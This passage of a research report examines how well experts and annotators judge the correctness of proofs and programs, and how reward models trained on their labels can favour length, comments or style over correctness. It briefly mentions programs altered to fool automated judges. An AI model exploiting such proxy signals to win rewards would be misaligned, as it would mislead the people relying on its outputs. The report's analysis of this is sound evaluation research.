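Weber then gave them up to 45 minutes for four harder arguments about number theory, which none of them specialised in. Five of the eight had time for only two arguments. One of the arguments was a correct proof that had appeared in the *American Mathematical Monthly*, and four participants could not decide whether one of its claims was justified. Everyone who reached a verdict on the proof was right, but several would have had to guess if everyone had been forced to choose.

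Weber also recorded how the mathematicians checked 225 individual claims. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They were unsure about the other 77 at first, then found a reason to accept them. They worked out what amounted to a proof for only 15 of these, used an informal argument for 33 and relied on examples for 19. Expert verdicts therefore rest partly on experience of what is usually true, which could mislead experts when a model writes plausible claims in a field unfamiliar to them.

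Mathematicians who find the same error may disagree about how serious it is. *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* describes how four professors scored undergraduates' proofs out of ten, and emphasises how difficult it was to judge the seriousness of errors. A preference label often requires this judgement, for example when one solution has a small gap and the other has a wrong calculation.

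### Experts who grade models' proofs

Since 2025, several projects have paid experts to grade proofs by language models on a much larger scale. Thirteen judges graded the corpus of 5,062 proofs mentioned above. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect, usually with an official solution for comparison, and could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. They finished in four weeks, an average of about 14 proofs per judge per day, including weekends.

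Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. If their errors were independent and equally likely on correct and incorrect proofs, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. This error rate is much lower than that of the students who judged programs in Wen's study, even though the proofs were hard.

But the judges probably erred more often on incorrect proofs than on correct ones. The coordinator who reviewed the disagreements found that most came from flaws that one judge had overlooked. About 57% of the proofs in the corpus were incorrect. If every disagreement came from a missed flaw, and the judges missed flaws independently, each judge accepted about 9% of the incorrect proofs. The real figure could be higher if the judges tended to miss the same flaws.

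After the first several hundred proofs, the judges also received a summary of possible problems with each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini and containing no verdict. They reported that the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. Their verdicts did not move noticeably closer to o4-mini's own, which suggests that they didn't simply follow it. By 2025, GPT-5 could grade about as well as the judges, matching their verdicts 90.8% of the time, close to the rate at which the judges matched one another.

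Agreement was lower on research-level mathematics. For *IMProofBench* (2025), several experts independently graded models' answers to 43 questions. Their scores for overall progress, from 0 to 3, were identical in 56.2% of 144 comparisons and within one point in 89.6%. In some of the disagreements, the model had cited a real theorem that applied to the problem, but the second grader marked the answer incorrect because they didn't know the theorem. Rejecting correct work in this way is the opposite of the undergraduates' error.

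The main graders for that benchmark knew their own questions better, so the researchers expect them to make this error less often. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tried to avoid this error by giving its 48 graders, all with doctoral-level training, only problems from fields they had published in. Two people graded each university-level proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The work took more than 1,000 hours, or about 21 hours per grader.

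In other projects, graders reached agreement partly by discussion. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), five experts scored proofs from 0 to 7, using reference solutions, a marking scheme for each problem and sometimes a model's assessment. Two of them independently graded more than 40% of the proofs and discussed their differences. Small differences were most likely for scores between 1 and 6, where the graders had to decide on partial credit. Discussion probably improves the final grades, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence of how accurate one expert would be alone.

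*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with experts on 840 olympiad solutions by 14 models. The models' average grades from the grader and from the experts had a correlation of 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But averaging cancels many errors on single solutions, so the grader can rank models well and still misjudge a particular proof. The paper therefore recommends using it alongside human checking.

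The graders in these projects had specialist knowledge and, depending on the project, reference solutions, marking schemes, second opinions and permission to abstain. Ordinary preference labelling is done under very different conditions, so the graders' results are closer to an upper limit for labels on proofs than to an estimate of what a typical annotator would achieve.

### From verdicts to preferences

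Few studies seem to measure pairwise preferences on mathematics directly. In the experiments above, people judged one solution at a time, unlike the developers in CodePrefBench.

A rough conversion is possible. Suppose an annotator accepts correct solutions with probability $t$ and rejects incorrect ones with probability $s$, independently. Shown a mixed pair, the annotator picks the solution they accept, and tosses a coin if they accept both or reject both. The chance of picking the correct solution is then

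$$ts + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[t(1-s) + (1-t)s\big] = \frac{t+s}{2}.$$

In Inglis and Alcock's data, we can treat the proof by contradiction as correct, as Selden and Selden did, and use the three clear mistakes as the incorrect solutions. For the students, $t$ is 61% and $s$ is 48%, so they would pick the correct solution about 55% of the time, and a label would carry less than 0.01 bits. For the mathematicians, $t$ is 58% and $s$ is 100%, so they would pick the correct solution about 79% of the time, and a label would carry about 0.26 bits. The mathematicians would err only when they rejected both solutions and tossed a coin. If they could declare a tie instead, they would never favour the wrong solution, and the average label would carry about 0.58 bits.

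These numbers come from only four arguments, so they are more an illustration of the conversion than a measurement. Annotators could also do better in real comparisons, because seeing two solutions side by side may draw their attention to the step where the solutions differ. If one solution to the equation above found 2 and 3 and the other found only 3, an annotator could substitute 2 and know in seconds which was right. Two proofs of the same true statement would reach the same conclusion, so the annotator would have no differing answers to check.

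The closest thing to preference data comes from a study of people who used models as mathematical assistants. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), participants ranging from undergraduates to professors worked on undergraduate-level proofs with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without knowing which model they were using. They rated every response from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness. They also ranked the models, with ties allowed, and most often preferred GPT-4. These rankings were based on whole conversations rather than on two answers to the same prompt. The researchers released 261 of the interactions.

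Participants rated both correctness and helpfulness themselves, so the study shows whether they preferred answers they believed to be correct, not how accurately they judged the mathematics. The two ratings rose together for all three models but sometimes diverged. One participant gave a GPT-4 response 2 for correctness because they thought it contained several critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness because it had the structure of a correct proof and mentioned a theorem that the proof needed. Participants considered other responses completely correct but not particularly helpful, for example because they were too long.

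## What people reward besides correctness

In the study of mathematical assistants, one participant gave a GPT-4 proof more credit for helpfulness than for correctness. An annotator choosing between two programs may likewise reward comments, a readable layout, a long explanation, a confident tone or obedience to the user's instructions. Researchers can test one of these features by varying it while keeping the program's behaviour the same. They can also look for patterns in large collections of real users' votes. However, votes only show which features tend to accompany winning answers, and a model that does well on one feature often does well on the others.

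### Comments and readability

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on comments in code. It uses 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The two programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in their number of comments, division into functions, use of time and memory, or readability. The researchers paid 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering experience to rate the pairs, and three people rated each pair. The scale ran from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second), with no midpoint.

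The researchers made the pairs for comments by having a small language model, CodeGemma-7B, write heavily commented versions of programs that had few comments. The share of lines that were comments or documentation differed by 26 percentage points on average. The gap is larger for the two median functions, where half of the non-blank lines in Answer B, the wrong function, are comments or documentation, and Answer A has none.

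The experts disagreed widely about comments. Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.93 points on average. If people picked one of $n$ options at random, with equal chances, the average difference would be

$$\frac{n^2-1}{3n},$$

which is 1.94 for six options. So the experts disagreed about comments almost exactly as much as people rolling dice would have. Some agreement could still be hidden in this figure, because people who mostly use the ends of the scale would differ by more than 1.94 if they rated at random. The average difference was 1.81 for dividing code into functions, 1.67 for time and memory, and 1.49 for readability. The agreement on readability is hard to interpret, because the researchers chose pairs in which the more readable program was also the less complex one.

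In one example, three experts compared two versions of a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. One strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two preferred the sparse one. The sparse version has a bug that the experts were not asked about. Given 0, it calls itself with negative numbers and crashes instead of printing its "Incorrect input" message.

Disagreement of this kind makes comments less of a threat to preference labels than they might seem. Earlier, annotators who gave correctness a weight of 0.4 and Answer B's presentation a weight of 1 chose the wrong median function 65% of the time. Suppose instead that 60% of annotators like Answer B's presentation that much and 40% dislike it equally. The share who choose B is then

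$$0.6\,\sigma(1 - 0.4) + 0.4\,\sigma(-1 - 0.4) \approx 0.47,$$

so a large enough group would favour the correct function, though only just. Strong tastes that differ between people act mostly as random error, unless a few people supply most of the labels, as in Anthropic's early data.

The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about ordinary labels. Mokhova and colleagues told the experts which version had more comments, and the experts rated about one pair every 40 seconds, so many may have rated the style description without reading the programs closely. The researchers also compared the outputs of the original and rewritten programs instead of running full test suites. Error output differed in about 14% of cases, but they kept these pairs because they attributed the differences to random test data and minor formatting.

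More importantly, the experts had no reason to look for bugs, because the task presented both programs as solutions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that programmers' tastes in comments differ, but it can't show whether comments make a wrong program look right. The study of model-written assertions is more relevant here. The researchers varied the explanations, so the loss of accuracy with poor explanations is a causal effect. However, they tested single lines of code, not whole commented programs.

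### Clarity and explanation in real votes

People who use coding tools see whole answers that differ in many ways at once. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these differences statistically in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. They analysed about 500 human votes from each of three settings and compared them with the choices of 13 models acting as judges.

| Setting | What the user compared | Typical difference between the answers | Engineers' agreement with the user |
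|---|---|---|---|
| Completion (Copilot Arena) | Two continuations of the code in an open file | 5 lines | 83% |
| Chat (Arena) | Two replies to a message | 123 lines | 70% |
| Edits (EDIT-Bench) | Two rewrites of a highlighted passage | 9 lines | 67% |

The last column shows how often a majority of engineers, judging the same pair, chose the same answer as the user. Each setting has only 30 examples, so the true figure for chat could easily be anywhere between about 52% and 83%. Still, the engineers often failed to predict what a user would prefer. Some of these users presumably knew things about their project that the engineers didn't, and others may have chosen carelessly.

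Mittal and colleagues discarded all votes in the completion data that favored the completion shown first. They suspected that users sometimes accept the first suggestion without reading the other, so that their votes don't reflect a comparison. The remaining votes came from people who had passed over the first suggestion and so had probably looked at both.

The analysis works in several steps. A language model reads a sample of pairs and proposes criteria on which the answers differ. Three engineers also review examples and write down their reasons for preferring one answer, which supply further criteria. After merging similar ones, the researchers had ten criteria for each setting. Another model, GPT-5.1, then marks which answer does better on each criterion, or calls it a tie. A logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the human votes:

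$$P(\text{choose the second answer}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i s_i\Big),$$

leaving out any constant term. Here $s_i$ is 1 if the second answer does better on criterion $i$, −1 if the first does, and 0 for a tie. The same regression for each judge's choices gives a second set of weights, and the gap between the two shows what the judge values more or less than people do.

For completions, most of the clearest gaps between the judges and people concerned two criteria. The judges gave more weight than people to "functional and logical alignment" (whether the code matches the expected behaviour) and less to "explicitness and clarity". GPT-5's weight on functional alignment was 0.574 higher than the human weight, which multiplies the odds of choosing the functionally better completion by $e^{0.574}$, or about 1.8. If people chose that completion 60% of the time, other things being equal, GPT-5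 would choose it about 73% of the time.

The functional scores come from a model reading the code, not from tests, so a preference for clear code with a lower score doesn't establish that people tolerate broken code. In one example, the task is to count, for each day, how many consecutive previous days had a share price no higher than the current one. One completion sets the first day's answer explicitly and starts its loop on the second day, while the other handles every day inside the loop. The user chose the explicit version, but five of eight judges chose the other. The explicit version received a lower functional score because it strayed from the minimal pattern. Handling the first day separately is an ordinary way to write a correct solution, so the user could prefer it for that reason without sacrificing correctness.

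In chat, several model judges gave more weight to explanation than people did. GPT-5's weight was 0.355 higher than the human one, and three other judges had gaps of 0.28 to 0.33. Mittal and colleagues summarise this as a human preference for shorter explanations, but the same gap could appear if people like explanations, only less than the models do. The researchers also kept only votes on single messages that asked for something like a code edit, and removed requests that were mainly for an explanation. People who had asked how some code works might well have given explanation more weight.

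Even so, the finding gives some reason to question the common worry that people favor answers with long explanations. The paragraph below Answer B, which makes a claim about lists of any length, might impress a model judge more than a developer who only wants the function.

The statistical evidence for these gaps is moderate. The researchers list 35 cases in which a judge's weight on a criterion differed significantly from the human weight. With 30 criteria and 13 judges, there are 390 possible comparisons, about 20 of which would pass a 5% test by chance. The test for each judge also treats the human weight as exact, although it is an estimate from about 500 votes. If that estimate is too high for clarity, every judge will seem to undervalue clarity. The judges also disagreed on direction in the edit data, where DeepSeek-R1 gave clarity less weight than people did and Skywork Critic, a model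 trained for judging, gave it more.

### Length and confidence

Each of the three settings had a criterion for brevity, and none of the 35 significant gaps between people and model judges involved it. Both may therefore favor brevity about equally, but this doesn't show how strongly either favors it.

Length is also hard to separate from other features. A longer answer may handle more cases, explain more, or repeat itself, and an annotator might reward one of these and dislike another. Arena's default ratings use a statistical adjustment called style control to separate the effects of style, such as length and formatting, from those of substance. The adjustment is useful for ranking models, but it can't determine whether a longer answer won because it was long or because the extra text was useful.

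There is even less evidence on whether people reward a confident tone. Mittal and colleagues told a model to consider tone of confidence and how answers deal with uncertainty when proposing criteria, but none of the 30 final criteria concerns either. Answers to coding requests may rarely differ much in tone, the merging step may have absorbed the difference into broader criteria, or the model may have missed it because it saw only small samples of pairs.

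Tone is different from a false claim, since Answer B's statement that the function works for lists of any length is wrong however it is phrased. An experiment on tone would have to keep the code and its claims the same and change only the wording, from "this works" to "this should work, but I haven't tested it". The assertion study varied the quality of the explanations, so it did not isolate the effect of tone.

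### Instruction following

Users often care how a program works as well as what it returns. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a function that computes the $n$-th Fibonacci number using a `for` loop. A recursive function can pass every test without meeting that request.

Whether following instructions is separate from correctness depends on the specification. If the user asked for a loop, a program without one is wrong by the user's standard, even if it would pass the tests. NVIDIA's guidelines also counted following instructions as part of correctness. Some preference labels that seem to depart from correctness may therefore differ only from the test results.

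To measure this kind of instruction following, Zhong and colleagues wrote 30 instructions about Python code that software can check. They drew mainly on Ruff, a tool that checks Python code against more than 800 rules of style and good practice. One instruction limits line length, another limits the number of branches in a function, and others require a particular documentation format. The researchers added suitable instructions to two existing benchmarks, covering everyday programming tasks and contest problems, and tested 31 models.

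They then compared the results with each model's coding rating on Arena, which summarises more than 800,000 votes. For each model they calculated

$$\alpha \times \text{IF} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{Func},$$

where Func is the percentage of the original problems that the model solved on its first attempt, and IF is the percentage of instructions it followed when given one at a time. They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and looked for the value at which the mixture correlated best with the ratings. On the everyday tasks this was 0.4 for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and 0.7 for the Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' ranks. The best mixtures for the contest problems were similar. Mixtures also did best when the researchers used ratings without style control.

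This association is between models' average behaviour and their average popularity, so it does not show how anyone chose between two particular answers. There are also several reasons to be careful with it.

A mixture of two imperfect measures usually predicts better than either alone. Suppose that Func and IF, put on the same scale, each correlate with the ratings at $\rho$ and with each other at $r$. Their average then correlates with the ratings at

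$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}.$$

Across the 24 models with published results on the contest problems, Func and IF correlate at about 0.62, so mixing them equally would raise a correlation of 0.70 to 0.78. The correlation would rise even if voters cared only about correctness and IF were just another sign of a capable model. Most Arena users presumably never ask for lines of at most 79 characters, so the IF score is at best an indirect measure of what they saw.

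The weights don't measure importance either, because correctness and IF scores vary by different amounts. On the contest problems, the models' correctness scores ranged from 22% to 85%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, while their IF scores had a standard deviation of about 7 points. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a model gains about 11 points in the mixture from being one standard deviation better at correctness, but less than 3 from being one standard deviation better at following instructions. On the everyday tasks, IF scores ranged from 65% to 89% while correctness varied much less, so the same weight of 0.4 gives instruction following far more influence.

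Zhong and colleagues tested how well instruction-following and correctness scores each predict the Arena ranking on their own. Instruction following predicted it better when the scores came from everyday programming tasks, by more than 0.1 in Spearman correlation, and correctness predicted it better when they came from contest problems. They infer that users value instructions more in daily programming and correctness more in contests. But both comparisons used the same Arena ratings and changed only the benchmark, so the difference can't come from voters wanting different things in the two situations.

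A more likely cause is that the everyday benchmark hardly separates the stronger models. GPT-5 solved 46.5% of the benchmark's problems, while Qwen 2.5 Coder, an older and generally weaker model, solved 49.4%. A test that ranks models in this order will predict their popularity badly, even if voters reward only working code.

Zhong and colleagues point out that Copilot Arena's rankings of models have weak or even negative correlations with scores on popular tests of correctness. The two measure different tasks, so this doesn't necessarily mean that programmers in their own editors care little about whether code works. The benchmarks ask for a complete function, whereas a Copilot Arena completion adds a few lines to a file with its own conventions. If some users accept the first suggestion without reading the second, that would weaken the correlation further.

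Rewarding obedience may also reduce correctness. Adding instructions to a problem made models more likely to write incorrect programs, although none of the instructions was about what the program should do. On the everyday tasks, the average number of problems solved fell by 2.5% with one instruction and 5.8% with five. It fell by 9.3% when the models first solved the problem and then received the five instructions one after another. Under those conditions, o4-mini was the worst affected of the leading models and lost 15.9% on contest problems. Claude 4 Opus, by contrast, did slightly better on everyday tasks when it received the instructions at the start.

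These drops are probably larger than typical instructions would cause. The researchers had removed instructions that an earlier test model followed more than 90% of the time without solving fewer problems, so the remaining ones were more likely to be hard to follow or to reduce the number of problems solved. The experiment gives some reason to expect that a model trained on labels that favour style would write more bugs, but it does not test this, because it changed prompts and involved no training.

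### When a wrong program is worth more

So far, this report has treated a label that favors an incorrect program as lost information about correctness, but one could argue that the annotator chose well. A readable program with a small, obvious mistake may be better for the user than a correct one that nobody can follow, because the user can fix the mistake in a minute and then has code they can maintain. On this view, developers who want labels to follow correctness more closely are asking annotators to ignore part of what users need.

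Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, tested part of this argument. They analysed answers from 46 of the 49 professional programmers they recruited at a large technology company. For each problem, taken from HumanEval, the programmers saw the problem itself, its tests, a correct reference solution and a program by one of five early code models. The programmers first judged whether the two programs would behave identically, without knowing which was the model's. After learning which program the model wrote, they rated how useful it would be as a starting point and estimated how much effort it would take to correct.

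Of 77 programs that passed the tests, all but two received an average rating of at least "somewhat useful". So did 90 (42%) of the 213 programs that failed. One program that counts the even and odd digits of a number fails some of its tests, but a programmer can fix it by taking the number's absolute value first. The error in the median function is of the same kind.

Programmers' ratings of a program's usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with the effort they expected it to save, and 0.87 with how accurate they thought it was. Dibia and colleagues conclude that effort matters at least as much as accuracy. The order of the questions may explain some of the difference. Programmers rated accuracy before they knew which program came from a model, then rated usefulness and effort one after the other once they knew, and people tend to keep consecutive answers consistent. Effort was also an estimate,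 because nobody repaired the programs.

The 42% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary output. The researchers deliberately included many problems on which judging by the tests and judging by similarity to the reference solution led to different results, so near misses were more common than in a random sample.

With these reservations, the ratings give a rough idea of how much correctness information would remain if annotators knew which program was right and still chose by usefulness. Suppose an annotator prefers a program rated at least somewhat useful to one rated lower, and tosses a coin otherwise. About 97% of passing programs meet this standard and 58% of failing ones do not, so the annotator would pick the passing program in about

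$$\frac{0.97 + 0.58}{2} \approx 78\%$$

of mixed pairs. A label would carry about 0.23 bits instead of 1. That is close to the estimate for a single developer in CodePrefBench, who was trying to identify the correct program and sometimes failed. Labels of the two kinds could therefore look equally noisy for entirely different reasons. Real comparisons should be more informative than this, because the calculation ignores how useful a program is beyond the threshold. An annotator who finds both programs useful would usually take the one that works.

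The study supports only half of the objection. Programmers valued some wrong programs, but there was little sign that they rejected correct ones for being hard to read. This may be because HumanEval functions are short. The maintainers in METR's study judged larger changes, and could reject code for poor quality even if it passed the tests. When other people have to maintain the code, a correct program that is hard to read may be worth much less.

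The defence also assumes that somebody notices the mistake. Dibia and colleagues gave every participant a correct solution and the tests, and an ordinary user has neither. Say that a working program is worth 1 to the user. An opaque but correct program costs $m$ in extra reading and maintenance. A readable but wrong one costs $c$ to fix if the user notices the error, which happens with probability $d$, and does harm $h$ if they don't. The wrong program is the better choice only if

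$$d(1-c) - (1-d)h > 1 - m, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d > \frac{1 - m + h}{1 - c + h}.$$

If the error is easy to fix ($c = 0.05$), opaque code is a burden of $m = 0.2$, and an unnoticed error does harm equal to the value of a working program ($h = 1$), the user must notice the error more than 92% of the time. Even if an unnoticed error did no harm beyond making the program worthless, the detection rate $d$ would have to exceed 84%. The students in Wen's study fell well short of that even before the model's training, and they were looking for errors, which a user who trusts the answer may not do.

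Readable code could raise $d$, because errors in it should be easier to find. Wen's results are consistent with this, as the programs that students wrongly accepted more often had also become harder to follow, though they had changed in other ways too. If readability does raise $d$, a preference for readable code would protect correctness to some extent. This argument is stronger for clear structure and names than for comments, which can misdescribe what the code does.

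The defence is therefore strongest when the annotator knows about the error, expects the user to find it, and thinks it is easy to fix. It fails for an annotator who chose Answer B because its comments made it look right. Separate questions about accuracy and usefulness, like those Dibia and colleagues asked, would distinguish the two annotators, but the answer about accuracy would still be the annotator's opinion. Programmers who had the tests and a correct solution in front of them gave accuracy ratings that correlated with the test results at only 0.66.

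## What reward models learn from these labels

Training a reward model finds a single way of scoring answers that fits all the labels as well as possible, rather than memorising each label. The resulting scores can be either more or less accurate about correctness than the annotators were.

### Better or worse than the annotators

A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on for two reasons. Random labeling errors partly cancel across similar pairs, and the reward model starts out as a language model already trained on a great deal of code and mathematics. If some internal feature of that language model tracks correctness, the reward model doesn't have to learn what a bug is from the labels, only that people prefer answers with this feature.

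A reward model may need little information to learn which feature tracks correctness. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate features, one of which tracks correctness perfectly, and annotators choose the correct answer in only 60% of mixed pairs (those with one correct and one incorrect answer), erring at random. Each label on a mixed pair then carries about 0.029 bits. Identifying one feature in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the theoretical minimum is about 340 such labels. Real training needs more, but the resulting reward model could choose the correct answer every time, even though the annotators were wrong in 40% of mixed pairs.

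Lin and colleagues found signs that reward models extract a signal from noisy labels. They trained one on Anthropic's chat data and used GPT-4, again an imperfect judge, to check a sample of the labels. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the labels for the 20% of pairs whose reward model scores differed most, and with less than half for the 20% whose scores differed least.

The same process will single out presentation if presentation predicts the labels better than correctness does. A reward model can even pick up a bias that its annotators don't have. Say that annotators judge only correctness and are right in 85% of mixed pairs, and that the correct answer happens to be the longer one in 60% of them. A reward model that can measure length but can't recognise bugs fits these labels best by always scoring the longer answer higher. It then matches

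$$0.6 \times 0.85 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 57\%$$

of the labels. The annotators chose the longer answer 57% of the time, and the reward model chooses it every time. When the correct answer is the shorter one, the annotators are still right in 85% of cases and the reward model in none.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) observed a milder version of this in *WorldPM*. They trained reward models on votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each question they sampled two answers and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, which gave them about 15 million pairs. Voters tended to favour longer answers and those with more formatting, such as lists and headings, and the reward models' choices correlated more strongly with both features. Early in training, one reward model agreed with voters on 82% of the pairs where they preferred the longer answer, but on only 57%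 of those where they preferred the shorter one. With more data, its agreement rose slowly on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and hardly changed on the others. Larger models relied less on style.

How much reward models learned about correctness from the votes also depended on the size of the base model. Wang and colleagues trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the same votes, and tested them on pairs with known right answers in code, mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. With more votes, the largest model's predictions improved on every test, while the smallest model's improved on none. The middle model improved slightly on one set of Python exercises and got worse on a harder set of code problems.

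### Benchmarks with known correctness

Researchers can't tell from agreement with new labels whether a reward model is more accurate than its annotators. If the annotators are right in 75% of mixed pairs, a reward model that is always right agrees with them in only 75% of those pairs. To measure the model's accuracy, researchers need pairs in which they know from another source which response is correct, and they have built such pairs in quite different ways.

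Frick, Li and colleagues introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, half of which tests correctness, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). They took problems from existing benchmarks, including competition mathematics from MATH and Python exercises from MBPP-Plus, had each of four language models answer every problem 32 times, and checked the answers automatically. They generally dropped problems on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were right. From each remaining set of 32 answers they drew five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, so guessing would score 50%. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so a reward model can't succeed just by recognising a stronger model's style, and the errors are ones the model made naturally.

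*RM-Bench* (2024) varies style as well as correctness, again with a chance level of 50%. For example, if each of the median functions could appear with or without comments, there would be four pairings: both plain, both commented, only the correct one commented, and only the wrong one commented. A reward model that gave correctness a weight of 0.4 and presentation a weight of 1 would always rank the first three correctly and the last one wrongly. Its average of 75% would hide a complete failure on one kind of pair. *RM-Bench* tested nearly 40 reward models and reports that even the best struggled to beat chance when style interfered.

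*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from new human prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes its 1,865 cases as falling into six subsets, one covering mathematics and none covering code. Except in a subset about ties, a reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so chance is 25%. Malik and colleagues report that models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, which has two answers per case. Much of this drop could come from the format, because a reward model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, independently, ranks it above all three only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time.

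*Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) introduces the broadest test for code, Themis-CodeRewardBench, which combines 13 existing and new datasets. It has about 8,900 pairs in eight programming languages, and random guessing would score 50%. Each pair tests one of five criteria: functional correctness, speed, memory use, readability and maintainability, or security. Most of the correctness pairs consist of a faulty program and a corrected one, both written by people, and about two-thirds come from programming contests and practice sites. The others include bugs that people inserted deliberately and bug fixes from public projects on GitHub.

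### The same reward models on different pairs

Several reward models were evaluated on both Frick's test and Paul's. Frick and colleagues also compared these models with Arena users' votes on prompts about code.

| Reward model | Correct answer, Python exercises | Agreement with votes on code | Correct answer, Themis pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 68% | 67% | 88% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 65% | 82% |
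| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 58% | 62% | 81% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 74% | 60% | 80% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 54% | 61% | 80% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 44% | 64% | 79% |
| Always the longer answer | 31% | 61% | Not tested |

The last row is an untrained baseline that always chooses the longer answer. It matched 61% of the votes on code, which beat seven trained reward models. On the Python exercises it was right in only 31% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter program would have been right in about 69%. That is higher than all but one of the reward models and AI judges in the paper's main results.

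That exception is the OffsetBias model, whose developers built training pairs in which the rejected answer was polished but wrong. It was the best at finding the correct program, but it matched fewer votes on code than the length rule did. This suggests that voters reward things besides correctness, though the two columns aren't strictly comparable because many of the pairs users voted on were presumably not mixed.

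The results on mathematics are less contradictory. Choosing answers to MATH problems by length was no better than chance, at exactly 50%, while the reward models in the main results scored between 63% and 79%. On the Python exercises, the reward models scored between 44% and 74%.

The gap between the first and last columns is at least as important. With the same training labels, InternLM2-7B-Reward did worse than chance on the exercises but scored 79% on the Themis pairs. A faulty program and its repaired version often differ in one small place, which may make the fault easier to detect than when the pair is two separate attempts by the same language model. Length may also be less misleading when people wrote both programs.

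On Themis-CodeRewardBench, Paul and colleagues found that most reward models did substantially worse on bug fixes from real projects than on contest code. Most also failed to distinguish programs that passed different proportions of the same tests, although this part of the benchmark has only 37 pairs. Many scored close to chance on speed, memory and security.

The source of a reward model's labels may not predict how accurately it judges correctness. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on HelpSteer2, which has human labels but no code prompts, and it scored 49% on Frick's Python exercises and 65% on MATH. CodeScaler learned from the results of running code. Its 8-billion-parameter version picked the correct program in 87.4% of the Themis pairs, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model of the same size, did so in 87.3%.

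CodeScaler and Skywork-Reward-V2 differed more on a harder test, a set of correct and incorrect programs altered with tricks known to fool automated judges. CodeScaler was right 72 to 75% of the time, depending on the programming language, and Skywork-Reward-V2 about 57%. Athene-RM-8B was at or below chance. Learning from execution may therefore matter most when a wrong program has been made to look right. However, these reward models also differ in their prompts, answers and training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

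### Changing the labels and keeping the base model

Training one base model on different labels gives better evidence. Paul and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, using pairs that concerned only one criterion at a time.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on correctness | Accuracy on readability |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 58.8% |
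| Readability only | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| Speed only | 74.9% | 60.2% |
| Memory only | 70.0% | 56.3% |
| All five | 91.8% | 86.1% |

Training on readability instead of correctness lowered the reward model's accuracy by nearly 14 percentage points. If errors are equally likely in both directions, the model's choice carries about 0.54 bits of information about correctness per mixed pair after training on correctness, and 0.21 bits after training on readability.

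But 76.6% is also well above chance for a reward model whose labels never concerned correctness. Pretraining probably explains part of this. Paul and colleagues also note that programmers often change what code does in the same edit that improves it in other ways. Some pairs labelled for readability may therefore have included a bug fix, which would have accidentally given the labels some correctness information.

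In the last row, the reward model trained on all five criteria was slightly better at correctness than the one trained on correctness alone, which is some evidence that adding labels about style doesn't make a model worse at judging correctness. Most of its training examples came with a description of the criterion, which ordinary preference labels lack, but a version trained without these descriptions still reached 90.6%. A more important difference from ordinary preference data is that each pair had been selected to show an improvement on a particular criterion. The experiment therefore didn't include the conflict that arises when one answer is correct, the other is more readable, and the annotator has to choose between them with a single label.

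Paul and colleagues took these labels from edits to real projects, contest results and errors they had introduced into model-written programs, not from people choosing which of two answers they preferred. The programs changed along with the criterion, and they do not describe equalising the number of pairs. So the 14 points are not an estimate of what a developer would gain by replacing human preferences with test results.

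In another experiment, Paul and colleagues tested the effect of general preference data. Before training their reward models on code, they trained them on about 110,000 pairs from existing datasets, covering qualities such as relevance and helpfulness in both ordinary text and code. In versions without the auxiliary training losses, leaving out this stage lowered accuracy on correctness from 89.4% to 86.4%, so the general data helped a little even when a large set of specialised pairs followed.

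WorldPM contains the most direct comparison of human labels from different sources. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums.

| Source of votes | Correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations | RM-Bench | Agreement with Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 57.7% | 60.9% | 60.2% |
| Reddit | 59.4% | 60.7% | 55.1% |
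| StackExchange | 62.1% | 72.5% | 62.8% |
| StackExchange, mathematics only | 62.0% | 75.0% | 62.9% |

With the same base model and number of labels, StackExchange votes produced better reward models than Reddit or Quora votes. People on StackExchange often ask questions with a definite answer, and some of them presumably try the answers before voting. But the posts also differed, so technical text may have helped as much as more careful voters. The first two columns also average over several subjects, including general knowledge in one and safety in the other.

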